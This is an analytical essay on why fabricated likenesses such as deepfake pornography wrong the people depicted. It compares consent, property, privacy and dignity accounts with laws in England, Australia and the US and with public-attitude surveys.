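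Kirkpatrick also responds to the comparison with fantasy. Shared rules can govern what people do to each other, including what they make, but a private thought isn't a "use" of anyone's image in that sense. A deepfake exists outside its maker's head and would still exist if he forgot about it. This is a good reason not to police thoughts, but it may not explain why the video wrongs the woman when an equally detailed daydream does not.

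Kirkpatrick concedes that some readers will see a private deepfake as an extension of fantasy, and calls the result an "intuition stalemate". The theory therefore aims only to explain the wrong to people who already believe there is one. Story and Jenkins, two philosophers who object strongly to spreading deepfake pornography, doubt that someone who makes it and guards it for his own use does anything inherently wrong. A ban on private creation should probably not depend on this argument alone. A more practical reason for a ban is that, outside thought experiments, no technology can guarantee that a file will stay hidden.

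### Creation and sharing in law

Lawmakers also disagree on this point. In England and Wales, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create a fabricated intimate image of an adult who does not consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The offence took effect in February 2026. Prosecutors do not have to show that the maker shared the image or wanted to upset anyone, so the man in Öhman's case would be guilty, even though the case assumes that nobody could catch him.

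Australia's 2024 federal offence applies to people who use a phone or internet service to transmit sexual material showing an adult without that adult's consent, whether the material is genuine or fabricated. Making a deepfake is not in itself a federal crime, but it raises the maximum sentence for someone who then transmits it from six years in prison to seven. The federal parliament has power over telecommunications but no general power over crime, which is mainly a matter for the states, and some states do punish creation. The limited scope of the federal offence therefore does not mean that Australian legislators thought private creation was harmless.

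American proposals for a more general right over digital replicas also focus on sharing. According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report*, a law firm's summary, the Copyright Office recommended a right that would cover commercial and non-commercial uses, but not the mere creation of a replica. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a proposed bill, would make people liable for making an unauthorised replica available to the public, or for distributing a tool designed mainly to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people. A company that offered an app for imitating one named singer could therefore be liable, while a fan who used the app at home and didn't share the result would not be.

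Making it an offence to create such depictions fits Benn's and Kirkpatrick's arguments well. But a legislator could also support this offence as a precaution, because pictures leak, or because victims would not have to prove who shared what. Someone who accepts Kirkpatrick's theory could still see reasons to limit the offence to sharing, since the police would have less reason to search people's private files.

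### Asking whether the person would object

Requiring permission is a demanding standard among friends. In *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, De Ruiter (2021) proposes a more flexible standard based on whether the depicted person would object to how the deepfake shows them. A deepfake can be acceptable if the person consented, or at least if the maker had no reason to think they would disapprove. De Ruiter also considers whether the deepfake deceives viewers and what its maker intended, but regards the person's objection as the most distinctive concern.

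De Ruiter bases this on a right to digital self-representation. The right forbids others to manipulate realistic images of a person's face or recordings of their voice to present them in ways they would object to, but it does not let people dictate everything that others post about them. Part of the justification comes from Kant, who held that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends. De Ruiter thinks this explains why a person's will matters but not why faces and voices matter so much. For that, De Ruiter turns to the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued that people do not merely have bodies but are their bodies. We recognise each other mainly by face and voice, so it is hard for someone to dissociate herself from a realistic video in which her face moves and reacts.

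In one of de Ruiter's examples, a husband puts his wife into a famous late-night television show. If he did not ask her first, he does her a small wrong under the strict consent test, but none under de Ruiter's test if she would enjoy the joke. Whether the picture on the Moon is wrong would likewise depend on what the colleague is like. De Ruiter's test is closer to how most people treat pictures of their friends.

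The disadvantage is that the maker has to predict someone else's reaction, and often has a motive to predict the convenient one. A husband may know his wife well enough to do this, but a stranger usually can't, except where nearly everyone would object, as with a fabricated nude. In the many other cases, the only reliable way to find out is to ask, and then de Ruiter's test amounts to the consent test.

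### Likeness as property

Sturino (2023), in *Deepfake Technology and Individual Rights*, by contrast, makes consent the only test. On this view, people own their likenesses as private property, and using one without permission is a kind of theft. There are therefore grounds to disallow any deepfake that uses a person's likeness without their consent, whether it shows a murder or something as harmless as a glass of water.

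Sturino regards this indifference to content as a strength. Under a defamation rule, someone must judge whether each clip damages a reputation, and people disagree about that. A fabricated clip of a man eating beef would seem harmless to most viewers but might disgrace him in a religious community that considers eating beef a sin. A property rule requires no such judgment. Sturino allows an exception where publishing a likeness is vital to the public interest, as when newspapers print the face of a violent suspect on the run. People could also waive their rights, perhaps through a service where they declare that anyone may use their face.

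Sturino uses fictional characters to show that a likeness can be property. Disney paid $4 billion for Marvel in 2009, presumably for the right to use characters such as Spider-Man. Sturino argues that if a company can own the likeness of someone who does not exist and cannot suffer, a real person should be able to own theirs. The example shows that the law can turn a likeness into property, but Marvel's claim to Spider-Man depends on its writers and artists having invented him, and people do not invent their own faces. Sturino suggests in a note that people put some labour into their appearance, but this applies more to a hairstyle than to facial features such as the nose.

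Identical twins show another limit. If one twin licenses her face for a deepfake and the other refuses, Sturino is inclined to say the deepfake does not violate the second twin's rights. Benn is more torn. The second twin reasonably fears that people will think the deepfake shows her, but the maker used no picture of her. She would have a case under a rule based on recognition, but probably not under one based on ownership.

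The American right of publicity is the closest existing law to Sturino's view. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977), the US Supreme Court sided with a human cannonball after a television station filmed and broadcast his act without permission. The Court reasoned partly that performers need an economic incentive to develop their acts. *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) looks more like a case about consent, because the singer Tom Waits refused to do advertisements at any price. He won damages from a snack company that had hired someone to imitate his voice.

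Kirkpatrick points out that a right that developed around commerce cannot fully explain why non-commercial uses wrong people. But some American law is broader. In an interview with Popp in *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, Rothman discusses students who use a video generator to mock their teachers. Pennsylvania's publicity statute may protect only people whose identities have commercial value, but judges in the state also recognise an older right that could apply even if a student gained only followers. Few teachers would use it, since suing is expensive and the likely damages are small.

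### The photograph at the hairdresser's

A test that requires permission for every use of a person's image forbids too much. Kirkpatrick considers a customer who shows a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger and asks for the same cut. The customer has used the stranger's image without consent, but nobody would call this wrong.

Kirkpatrick replies that our authority covers a specific use of our features, in which software processes them to simulate our presence. The hairdresser only looks at the photograph, and a painter who works from it interprets the stranger through her own skill. This last distinction matters more for cartoons and drawings.

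But a small change to the example brings the difficulty back. Suppose the photograph shows only the front of the stranger's head, so the customer uses an app to generate a realistic view from behind. The app has processed the stranger's features to simulate a view that no camera recorded, yet the stranger seems to have no more to complain about than before. Kirkpatrick could say that the picture attributes no action to the stranger and so takes nothing from their authorship. This would excuse the view from behind but not the picture of the colleague in a spacesuit, which is about as harmless.

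A better reply is to accept that these pictures do wrong people, but only slightly. Someone who cuts across the corner of a lawn is trespassing, and the homeowner would be within her rights to complain, even if the complaint were petty. Moral theories can recognise trivial wrongs, and lawmakers can leave them alone. But lawmakers then need a way to tell which unpermitted pictures are trivial, and they cannot use the lack of permission to decide, since all of the pictures lack it.

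Benn avoids the problem by requiring consent only when the content, context or use of an image demands it. Pornography is the main case, and Benn suggests others, such as using someone's picture to advertise a product, illustrate an article about obesity or deliver a fake political speech. These are sensible examples, and they all seem to tie a person publicly to something that people expect to decide about for themselves. On that reading, the colleague has no serious complaint about being shown on the Moon, unless the newsletter was using the picture to recruit for a space company.

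### Why sexual pictures need special permission

Benn's list makes sexual images the central case without fully explaining why. Räsänen (2026) develops this point in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn* using the case of Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister. In 2024 she sought €100,000 in damages over deepfake pornography of her that two men had allegedly made and put online. Räsänen asks us to imagine that the men had instead made a video of her eating an apple or playing the piano. She would not have consented to that either, but hardly anyone would think it as bad. Consent is lacking in both cases, so its absence cannot explain the difference.

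Räsänen then sets out a dilemma, adapted from David Benatar's 2002 argument about casual sex. If sex is special because it is a private expression of love, then people who sell sexual videos of themselves on OnlyFans, a subscription website, also go against what makes it special. If sex is no more special than eating, then there is nothing wrong with OnlyFans, but a fabricated sex video should be no worse than a fabricated video of someone eating an apple. Räsänen claims only that it is inconsistent to accept sex work while treating sexual deepfakes as worse than other deepfakes, and does not defend deepfake pornography or condemn sex work.

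The first part of this argument weakens the consent account less than it seems to. Stealing a pencil and stealing a car are both wrong because the owner did not agree, but that does not make them equally serious. Similarly, consent can determine whether a depiction wrongs someone while something else determines how badly. A defender of the consent account still has to explain what that something else is.

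Räsänen considers several explanations of why sexual deepfakes are wrong. One is harm, but Räsänen replies that a sexual violation can be wrong even when the victim never learns of it and suffers no harm. Another is damage to reputation. In a deeply racist society, a fabricated video might ruin someone's reputation by showing them chatting with a person of another race, but the racists would be at fault. Similarly, if being filmed having sex is nothing to be ashamed of, the people who think less of Meloni are at fault. Räsänen also doubts that most of us would find sexual deepfakes acceptable if they stopped damaging reputations. A third explanation is that they mainly wrong people who regard sex as significant. This would imply that fabricating pornography of an OnlyFans model is less wrong, a conclusion few people would accept.

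The most promising candidate comes from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, who holds that sexual autonomy is more important than other kinds. Räsänen argues that the best explanation for this is that sex is special, which again leads to condemning OnlyFans.

This last step seems mistaken, because a choice can matter enormously even if there is no single right way to make it. A liberal society lets people convert, lose their faith or preach for money online. A fabricated video of a Muslim woman being baptised would still be far worse than one of her eating an apple. Religion matters so much to people that the decision has to be their own, which explains both why they are free to make it and why she could object to the video. The same could be true of sex. A woman can sell sexual videos of herself and object to fabricated ones without contradicting herself, because in both cases she is insisting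 that the decision is hers.

Räsänen could still ask why people care so much about controlling this part of their lives. A full answer would probably mention intimacy, or the long history of men using sex to degrade women. The consent account would then rely on the privacy and dignity accounts to determine which permissions matter most.

### When the person has agreed

The opposite worry is that consent may be too easy to obtain. Rothman told Popp that the terms of service of X and Instagram give the companies a licence to use uploads however they want, which could include making digital replicas of users. If clicking "accept" counts as consent, the test protects almost nobody.

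Benn replies that users rarely understand such terms and often cannot practically refuse them, so their agreement is consent in name only. Benn also argues that consent to sex and to sexual images works differently from other consent. A relative may approve surgery for an unconscious patient but may not agree on the patient's behalf to sex or to the making of pornography. Benn thinks that nobody can give open-ended consent to such images either. A similar question arises when AI companies ask users to confirm that they have permission to use the faces they upload.

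A contract can authorise depictions that the person never knowingly agreed to. In The Regulatory Review's *Reintroduced No FAKES Act Still Needs Revision* (2025), Rothman criticised an earlier version of the Senate bill that would have let people license their digital replicas for ten years at a time. A licence had to include a "reasonably specific" description of the intended uses, but a court might accept a phrase as vague as "in audio-visual works". An authorised representative could also sign without the person's knowledge. Rothman warned that someone's replica could then appear in pornography with full legal authority, which might undo some of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's protection. Young athletes, singers and models are especially exposed because many have already signed sweeping contracts with managers.

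The 2026 text from the U.S. Senate deals with part of this. A living adult would have to sign the licence personally. A licence for someone under 18 would need a court's approval, could last no more than five years and would end when they turned 18. But a licence would still need only a "reasonably specific" description of uses, and a company could keep using the replicas it had authorised after it expired.

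All of these are defects in how people give consent, and a stricter consent rule could correct them. Rothman's own standard is that people should have knowingly agreed to the exact way they are depicted. An actor would then approve each new scene instead of signing once for ten years of them. Film studios would find this slow and expensive, and some actors would happily skip it, but the consent account seems to require it.

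The account is harder to apply to people who fully understand what they are selling. The bill would bar living people from selling the right to their replica outright, and ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act Needs Changes to Protect Video Games* (2026), from a technology policy think tank, supports this as a safeguard against coercion. Rothman favours such a ban even when the seller is willing, and compares it to the laws that stop people from selling their votes or themselves into slavery. The ban would be strange if a likeness were ordinary property, as Sturino's argument suggests, because owners can normally sell what they own.

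The ban is easier to defend if we think of consent as continuing authority. A singer who sells her voice at 19 has no say at 30 over what it is used to sing, much as if she had agreed to sex once and could never change her mind. Rothman's second reason for the ban is that everyone suffers when replicas of people circulate and nobody depicted has any continuing control over them. The singer's consent does not rebut this reason, because it concerns harm to the public.

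De Ruiter describes a case in which the depicted person undoubtedly consents. An extremist politician's campaign team secretly orders a fabricated recording of the politician making inflammatory remarks about a minority, hoping to raise ethnic tensions and win votes. Everyone can tell that it is a deepfake, so the politician can easily deny responsibility for the remarks. The recording passes the consent test because the politician, the only person whose permission the test requires, has agreed to it. Members of the minority have the most reason to object, but the recording does not depict them and nobody consulted them.

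## Judging a depiction by dignity

The dignity account can explain why members of the minority object to the politician's recording, which presents them as less than equals. But a genuine speech with the same words would do that too, so their complaint isn't about being depicted. The test for a synthetic likeness is whether making or showing it treats or presents the person depicted as less than an equal who deserves respect.

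Sexual or private content does not determine whether an image passes this test. Suppose a surgeon generates a picture of how a patient's chest will look after reconstruction. The picture is a fabricated nude of a real person, but it passes because he made it to help her decide about her own body. Now suppose some students fabricate a video of a Muslim classmate eating from a dog's bowl. The video fails, though nothing in it is sexual. It reveals no secret, so the privacy account gives little reason to object to it. On the consent account the video is wrong, but for the same reason as the picture of the colleague on the Moon. Only the dignity account directly explains why the video is so much worse.

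### Three meanings of dignity

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes dignity as a high rank that older societies reserved for nobles, who could demand deference from others, and that modern societies have extended to everyone. This makes "every man a duke, every woman a queen", in a phrase that Goodyear quotes. A picture violates dignity in this sense when it demotes someone, for example by showing them as an animal, a slave or a plaything.

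The philosopher Michael Meyer instead connects dignity with people's control over how they appear to others, which the sociologist Erving Goffman described in detail. Goffman compared people to actors who keep up a "front" that fits social norms and hide backstage whatever does not. Their "face" is the good standing they claim in an encounter, which society only lends them. A deepfake threatens dignity in this sense because it puts someone on stage in a role they did not choose.

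Another meaning of dignity comes from Kant, who held that things have a price and people have a dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by something of equal value, but a person cannot, so we must never treat people merely as means. The German constitution of 1949 begins by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig interpreted this to mean that the state must not degrade anyone to a mere object or a replaceable quantity. Germany's Constitutional Court adopted this "object formula". In 2006 it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because this would treat the innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. The court had conceded in 1970 that the formula gives only general guidance, since laws make people their objects all the time. Treatment violates dignity only if it also calls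 into question the person's standing as someone with a will of their own, or shows contempt for their worth.

These meanings of dignity can lead to different verdicts on the same depiction. The fabricated video of the shy accountant pulling a child from a river does not demote him, because it makes him look braver than his neighbours, but it does take away some of his control over how they see him. Whether it uses him as a mere object depends on who made it and why. A friend who made it to cheer him up probably did not use him this way, but a company that made it to advertise lifejackets without paying anyone to play the hero probably did.

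If dignity means control over one's appearance, the dignity account adds little to the consent account, because every picture made without permission reduces that control. A similar overlap exists in law. German courts base the protection of a person's image partly on dignity, while the American right of publicity is now mostly commercial. Yet Karabegovic (2026) compared the European right to one's own image with the right of publicity and concludes that, for deepfakes, both serve to prevent others from appropriating a person's identity without authorisation.

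The ideas of dignity as equal rank and as a ban on using people as objects do more to separate dignity from consent, but they lead to different conclusions about private pictures. The man in Öhman's case, who makes a sexual video that nobody else can ever see, uses a woman as an object for his own pleasure. It is less obvious that he lowers her rank, since he presents her to nobody but himself. The ban on using people as objects also needs the German court's requirement of contempt, or something like it, to excuse the customer who shows a hairdresser a stranger's photograph, because he too uses the stranger as a means.

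### Goodyear's three harms

Goodyear starts from what happens to victims and uses "dignity" to name three connected harms. One is loss of control over how they present themselves, since the maker of a deepfake can move someone's likeness like a puppet. Another is damage to reputation. Someone could lose their job over a fabricated clip of them taking drugs or supporting a terrorist group, and even viewers who distrust the clip may associate the person with what it shows. Some journalists in the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA worried that merely appearing on a T-shirt or as a doll would damage their professional reputations.

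The last harm is shame. Goodyear cites the philosophers Jean-Paul Sartre and Martha Nussbaum. Sartre used the term "pure shame" for the feeling of being an object in someone else's eyes, and Nussbaum wrote that unwanted exposure gives people a "diminished status" that they often come to accept. Deepfakes of one woman made her so ashamed that she gave up writing.

The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove had sorted privacy harms into separate types, such as reputational, psychological and autonomy harms. Goodyear thinks this separation hides how one harm leads to another. Someone loses control of her image, other people think less of her, and she becomes ashamed and withdraws from them. Goodyear uses "dignity" for the whole sequence.

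Goodyear argues that most of this harm comes from spreading a deepfake, although making one already takes away some control. There are also practical reasons to regulate distribution. American courts are reluctant to ban technologies with lawful uses, users can easily remove watermarks, and it is hard to build a filter that blocks harmful pictures but not legitimate expression.

This is a plausible account of the damage, but it works less well as a test. On Goodyear's definition, dignity protects people's social standing against depictions that break social norms and would shame them. Whether a picture violates someone's dignity would then depend partly on what their neighbours disapprove of. The definition also has trouble with a person who refuses to be ashamed. Goodyear rightly says that unpermitted sexual depictions undermine even a sex worker's autonomy, but that is the consent account's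 complaint. Waldron's and Kant's ideas of dignity explain her case better. Even if she laughs at the video and loses no friends or work, its maker has treated her as a toy and failed to respect her equal worth, though he could not take it away.

### Virtual domination

In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) use the term "virtual domination" for invading a person's autonomy by depicting her in fabricated sex to which she did not agree. Their main evidence comes from the early deepfake forums on Reddit, where users ordered videos of particular actresses performing particular acts. Rini and Cohen compare this to choosing the paint for a car or the toppings for a pizza.

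Rini and Cohen draw on an older feminist debate. In the 1970s and 1980s, Andrea Dworkin and Catharine MacKinnon argued that pornography presents women as objects for men's gratification. Other feminists replied that women can make pornography on their own terms, and that critics should respect the choices of performers and directors. Without trying to settle this debate, Rini and Cohen argue that the defence does not apply to deepfake pornography, because the women it depicts made no such choices.

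At the time, most deepfakes put one woman's face on another woman's body, which the journalist Samantha Cole called "frankenporn". Rini and Cohen point out that the resulting figure cannot have a will of her own, because she is assembled from two people and wants only what the maker decides. She is like a character in a novel, except that she has a real woman's face. The maker treats women as sets of replaceable parts, which is almost literally what Kant and Dürig had in mind.

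But the people who watch these videos do not treat the face as replaceable. They ask for a particular celebrity, former girlfriend or acquaintance. Rini and Cohen infer that they want power over her as well as sexual pleasure. That seems right about someone who orders a video of a woman who has rejected him, but it is less certain about every user, since a fan might simply find one actress more attractive than another. The domination need not depend on the user's motive, though, because he has made a figure with her face that cannot refuse him.

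The performer whose body appears in the video has a complaint too. Alia James, a retired performer, told Cole that these videos show a "complete lack of respect" for the performers as well as the actresses. A rule that protects only people whom viewers can identify may not protect the performer, because the editing has removed her face. Newer generators create a body instead of using footage of a real one, so there may no longer be a single performer with a complaint, but the woman whose face appears still has the same complaint.

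Rini and Cohen also describe "illocutionary harm", which a person suffers when someone illegitimately forces them to say something they did not want to say. A deepfake can do this without being sexual or deceiving anyone. According to a political legend, Lyndon Johnson once told an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent had sex with pigs. When the aide objected that nobody would believe it, Johnson replied that he only wanted to make the man deny it. In Rini and Cohen's modern version, the rumour is a deepfake. Most people realise that it is fake, but comedians joke about it and reporters keep asking about it until the politician has to call a press conference. On their account, he has suffered an illocutionary harm even if everyone believes his denial.

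The gay classmate whose parents asked about the fabricated kiss was in a similar position, and so is anyone whom a deepfake shows expressing a view they really hold but had kept private. Waldron's idea of equal rank fits this harm well, because equals normally decide which subjects to discuss. Still, people often have to answer rumours and hostile questions, and not every unwelcome question degrades them. The pig video is degrading mainly because of what it forces the politician to deny.

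Rini and Cohen's most speculative suggestion is "panoptic gaslighting", in which so many fabricated recordings of a person exist that the person begins to doubt their own memories. This would undermine the person's sense of who they are, even if each recording were harmless on its own.

### Women as a group

Most sexual deepfakes depict women. *Pornographic Deepfakes and Ugly Social Facts*, an article on defamation law, quotes a study in which pornography made up 98 percent of online deepfake videos and women or girls made up 99 percent of the targets. The first figure may be out of date, because many people now use video generators for jokes and advertisements. The second would have to fall very far before women and girls were no longer the majority of targets.

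Critics argue from this pattern that sexual fabrications degrade women as a group. This can be a claim about causes, that the practice leads people to treat women worse, or about meaning, that it presents women as things for men to order, whatever viewers go on to do. The figures on whom deepfakes target matter to both claims, but they do not show that watching deepfakes changes anyone's behaviour. The claim about meaning has more direct support in the forums Cole studied, where users encouraged each other to feel entitled to women's bodies. But those users were enthusiasts, and a teenager who tries a nudifying app once may never have visited such a forum.

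The claim about meaning also helps with a problem in Öhman's theory. On that theory, the woman in a private video seemed to have only a share in a complaint that belongs to women generally. The man in the office humiliates his colleague by putting her in a role that many men have given women before. She can object that he has demoted her in particular. The other women in the office can object that he thinks of women this way, and they may wonder whether he will use their snapshots next.

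This applies to other groups as well as women. In a 2020 survey that Goodyear cites, 56.4 percent of lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had experienced image-based sexual abuse, compared with 35.4 percent of heterosexual respondents. Goodyear adds that sexual pictures of gay and bisexual men can reinforce a stereotype that they are driven by lust.

A fabricated sexual video of Kirkpatrick's rich, white, heterosexual man does not draw on a history of treating people like him as objects. It can still present him as a toy, so it can be wrong on the dignity account without any reference to groups. The history of treating women as objects makes a similar video of a woman worse, because viewers already know the role it places her in.

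### Laws against outrageous depictions

Lawmakers rarely say they are punishing degradation. Sobel (2026), in *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, points out that American laws against pornographic deepfakes prohibit "digital forgeries", "false" images or media "indistinguishable" from "authentic" recordings. Yet most of them also cover pictures that convey nothing false and that a reasonable viewer can easily recognise as fabricated. Sobel argues that these laws really ban certain outrageous depictions as such, and are right to, because the pictures cause harm whether or not anyone believes them.

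Sobel reached this conclusion by surveying the statutes, as law professor Jacob Noti-Victor explains in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about new legal scholarship. A typical law forbids distributing realistic sexual pictures of identifiable people. Prosecutors or victims need not show that the distributor meant to deceive or harm anyone, and labelling the picture "fake" is no defence.

Sobel then compares these features with defamation, the right of publicity and the privacy torts, and finds that none of them fits a labelled, non-commercial fake well. The closest match combines two torts, taking the use of another person's likeness from appropriation and the requirement that it be highly offensive from false light. In a 2024 draft, Sobel argued that the statutes go beyond privacy and defamation law because they address a different wrong, not because they were carelessly drafted.

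This creates a problem under the First Amendment. US courts usually strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content, unless the government shows that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They are especially suspicious of laws that punish expression for being outrageous. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a protester for burning the American flag, however offensive onlookers found it. Sobel places bans on sexual deepfakes in the same "disfavored category" as bans on flag burning. Courts have sometimes upheld bans on outrageous depictions by treating fictional pictures as if they recorded real events, but Sobel thinks this will be difficult with laws that openly cover labelled fakes.

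A man who writes a sexual story about a named colleague has produced an offensive fiction about a real person, just as the maker of a sexual deepfake has, but American courts generally refuse to treat such a story as a crime. Noti-Victor suggests that the realism of a deepfake might justify treating it differently. This has some merit, since a picture lets viewers look at a person in a way that a story does not. But a defender of the ban would have to show that this extra harm is great enough to justify punishing speech.

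Despite these doubts, states across the political spectrum have passed new laws in response to the harms of AI-generated pornography and political misinformation, as Mei (2026) observes in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*. According to UNC School of Law's *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, 46 states had laws on sexually explicit deepfakes by September 2025, and these laws have largely succeeded because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. But nudity alone is not obscene under American law, so this exception would probably not cover the nude picture of the colleague.

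Pascale (2023), in *Deeply Dehumanizing, Degrading, and Violating*, therefore proposes making deepfake pornography a new category of unprotected speech, like sexual images made by altering photographs of real children. That would answer Sobel's worry, but the Supreme Court has been reluctant to recognise new categories, and in 2010 it declined to do so even for videos of animal cruelty.

Feldman (2026), a law professor, would avoid the problem by building on people's existing right to control commercial uses of their image. Feldman wants a ban on turning a photograph of any real person into a fabricated picture of them. This rule does not single out outrageous pictures, so it may look more neutral to a court. It is also far broader and would ban the picture of the colleague on the Moon. A legislator who wants to ban only degrading pictures has to say what makes them degrading, which makes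 American courts suspicious.

The comparison with flag burning is imperfect, because a burning flag offends onlookers but depicts nobody. A woman shown in a fabricated nude has a complaint even if every viewer enjoys it. This is a reason to describe the wrong as degrading a particular person rather than as "outrageous", which suggests that the viewers' reaction is what matters. That description may not satisfy a court, however, because burning an effigy of a president also degrades a particular person, and few Americans would want to make it a crime.

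### Whether dignity is too vague

Even people who think degradation is wrong may doubt that anyone can define it. The philosopher Ruth Macklin called dignity "a useless concept" in 2003, arguing that it means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy. American judges have done little to clarify the term. Goodyear cites a study that found the word in more than 900 Supreme Court opinions, with many different meanings.

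Macklin's objection succeeds against a rule that merely forbids pictures that "violate human dignity". It is weaker against the narrower test of whether a picture demotes someone or treats them with contempt. The video of the student with the dog's bowl and the picture of the colleague on the Moon both ignore someone's autonomy, so autonomy alone cannot explain why the video is worse. Macklin could reply that respect for persons explains it, but then she would accept the distinction and object only to the word "dignity".

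Borderline cases remain, such as a fabricated picture of a colleague in a bikini on a beach. It might be a harmless holiday joke or a way of inviting other men to look at her body, and people who know the office may disagree about which. Such doubt is acceptable in a moral judgment, but people need to know in advance what counts as a crime. Lawmakers who adopt a dignity rule should therefore list the kinds of picture it covers, such as sexual pictures or pictures that show people as animals.

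### Shame and the taste of the majority

Such a list risks being based on whatever the majority finds disgusting. The legal scholar Brenda Dvoskin raises a related concern about sexual privacy, asking whether changing the stigma attached to nude images could reduce the harm of exposure. If so, a law that treats every fabricated nude as a disaster for the woman in it may strengthen the belief that her body is shameful.

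Goodyear replies that victims suffer from this stigma now, whatever might be true in a less prudish society. This is a good reason to help them, but it does not show that the picture degrades them for any reason other than prudishness. A better reply is that the degradation lies in how the maker treats the person. In a village where everybody goes naked without embarrassment, a fabricated nude of a neighbour would be about as harmless as the picture on the Moon, and the dignity test should allow it. But if a man in the village fabricated a video of her crawling on a leash and begging for his attention, she could object just as strongly as anyone else.

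Local customs still matter, because they determine which acts express contempt. Spitting at someone's feet is an insult largely because people understand it as one, but the contempt is still real. In his work on hate speech, Waldron argues that the law should protect people's equal standing, but not shield their feelings from offence. Suppose someone in a conservative town fabricates a picture of two local men kissing. Most residents may find it outrageous, but showing the men as a couple does not present them as inferior. The men may object on grounds of privacy or consent, but a dignity rule should not condemn the picture because the neighbours dislike it.

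A jury in that town might not apply the distinction so carefully, which is a reason to prefer specific rules over a general ban on degrading pictures. It also counts against using "outrageous" as a legal test, since jurors would judge by their own outrage.

### People who agree to be degraded

Dignity rules can also take decisions away from the people they protect. The best-known example concerns a live show. In the early 1990s Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, was paid to let nightclub customers throw him onto a mattress while he wore protective clothing. A mayor banned one of these events, and in 1995 France's highest administrative court upheld the ban, ruling that the show violated human dignity even though he took part freely. Wackenheim argued that the ban had put him out of work, and that having a job was part of his dignity. He took his case to the UN Human Rights Committee,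 which rejected it in 2002.

A similar rule for synthetic likenesses could stop an adult performer from licensing her face for a humiliating scene. She might reasonably say that officials who overrule her also treat her as less than an equal. A strict Kantian could answer that nobody may give up their own dignity, but this will persuade few people who do not already agree.

A more moderate answer is that agreement often changes what a picture expresses. A comedian who helps write a sketch in which software makes her appear to fall face-first into a cake is helping to make the joke, whereas she would be only its target if strangers made the same clip to mock her. On this view, applying the dignity test includes considering what people agreed to, and there is usually no reason to overrule them. This works only if she knew what she was agreeing to, which a broad licence signed by her manager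 would not ensure.

One person's agreement does not answer other people's objections. Other people with dwarfism might have felt that Wackenheim's show encouraged strangers to treat them as things to throw, and other women might object to what the performer's scene suggests about them. These objections deserve consideration, but they would apply just as much if she had acted out the scene on camera. A legislator who allows her to do that has little reason to stop her from licensing a fabricated version.

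## Checking the verdicts against what the public and depicted people say

Philosophers and lawyers often appeal to what most people think about fabricated pictures. Öhman expects most people to condemn the hidden video, and Räsänen says hardly anyone would mind a fabricated video of Meloni eating an apple as much as a sexual one. Keren-Paz relies on the claim that the public considers fabricated intimate images about as harmful as genuine ones. Researchers can check such claims by describing pictures to people and changing one detail at a time to see whether their judgments change.

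The accounts lead to different predictions. If the wrong is deceiving viewers, or giving them what looks like private information, a clear label saying the picture is fake should make it less wrong. On Keren-Paz's version of the privacy account, which also covers false information, a label should make less difference. If the wrong is the lack of permission, a label should make no difference, and the scene and the maker's motive should affect at most how serious the wrong is. If the wrong is degradation, people should care more about what the picture shows and why someone made it than about permission.

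### What opinions can show

A survey can show whether an account explains people's actual objections, which is much of what its defenders promise, but it cannot settle which account is true, because most people could be mistaken. The results also depend heavily on what respondents are asked.

Desroches, Hull and colleagues' *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,700 people in England and Wales in April 2025. Ninety-two percent agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but about a quarter accepted or felt neutral about making, viewing, sharing or selling one without the depicted person's consent. Protothema's *The normalization of digital sexism* (2025) divides this quarter into 13 percent who saw nothing wrong and 12 percent who were neutral or unsure. Together, the figures imply that at least one in six respondents thought sexual deepfakes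 harmful but did not condemn them. Most respondents also thought having a phone stolen was more harmful.

People therefore seem to treat "Is it harmful?" and "Is it wrong?" as different questions, and many surveys include only the first. Henry, Beard and Berryessa (2024), in *Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries*, found that people in every country they surveyed, especially women, considered such pictures harmful. The survey had more than 16,000 respondents and is good evidence that the concern is not limited to a few countries. But *Deepfakes at Face Value* holds that a private deepfake wrongs the person depicted without harming them, and a rating of harm cannot measure that kind of wrong.

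Ratings of harm also depend on who the victim is. In *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (2025), Eaton, Scott and colleagues showed 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia a computer-generated nude picture and asked them to judge it as a case of deepfake abuse. The researchers varied the victim's sex and race. Participants thought the pictures harmed women more than men. American participants also thought making the picture harmed a Black woman less than a white or East Asian one.

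The first result is roughly what the dignity account predicts, since a history of treating women as objects makes such a picture worse. But by the same reasoning, a Black woman's complaint should be at least as strong as a white woman's, because American slaveholders portrayed Black women as promiscuous to excuse sexual violence against them. Eaton and colleagues call the second result gendered racism, and it is a good reason not to judge how serious a wrong is from survey responses.

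Men and women also disagree about whether it matters that the person depicted is a celebrity, so no account of the wrong can match both groups' judgments. According to PsyPost's *New research links deepfake to psychopathic tendencies*, men judged deepfake pornography of celebrities less harmful and less criminal than that of other people, while women made no such distinction.

### Whether a label helps

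Kugler and Pace (2021), in *Deepfake Privacy*, asked a representative sample of American adults about deepfake videos made without the consent of the person shown. Participants thought pornographic deepfakes were extremely harmful, and labeling them as fictional did not make them seem any less wrong. Other deepfakes seemed substantially less wrong with a label, and also less wrong if they didn't show something inherently defamatory, such as illegal drug use.

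No single account predicts both halves of this result, because the label should have helped with the pornography too if deception were the whole problem, and with none of the videos if missing permission were. The simplest explanation is that people object to a fabricated video of drug use mainly as a lie, as they would to defamation, and to fabricated pornography for some other reason. Kugler and Pace draw a similar conclusion for American law. They want courts to treat bans on deepfake pornography like bans on sharing genuine intimate images, and think defamation law is probably the only way to deal with other deepfake videos.

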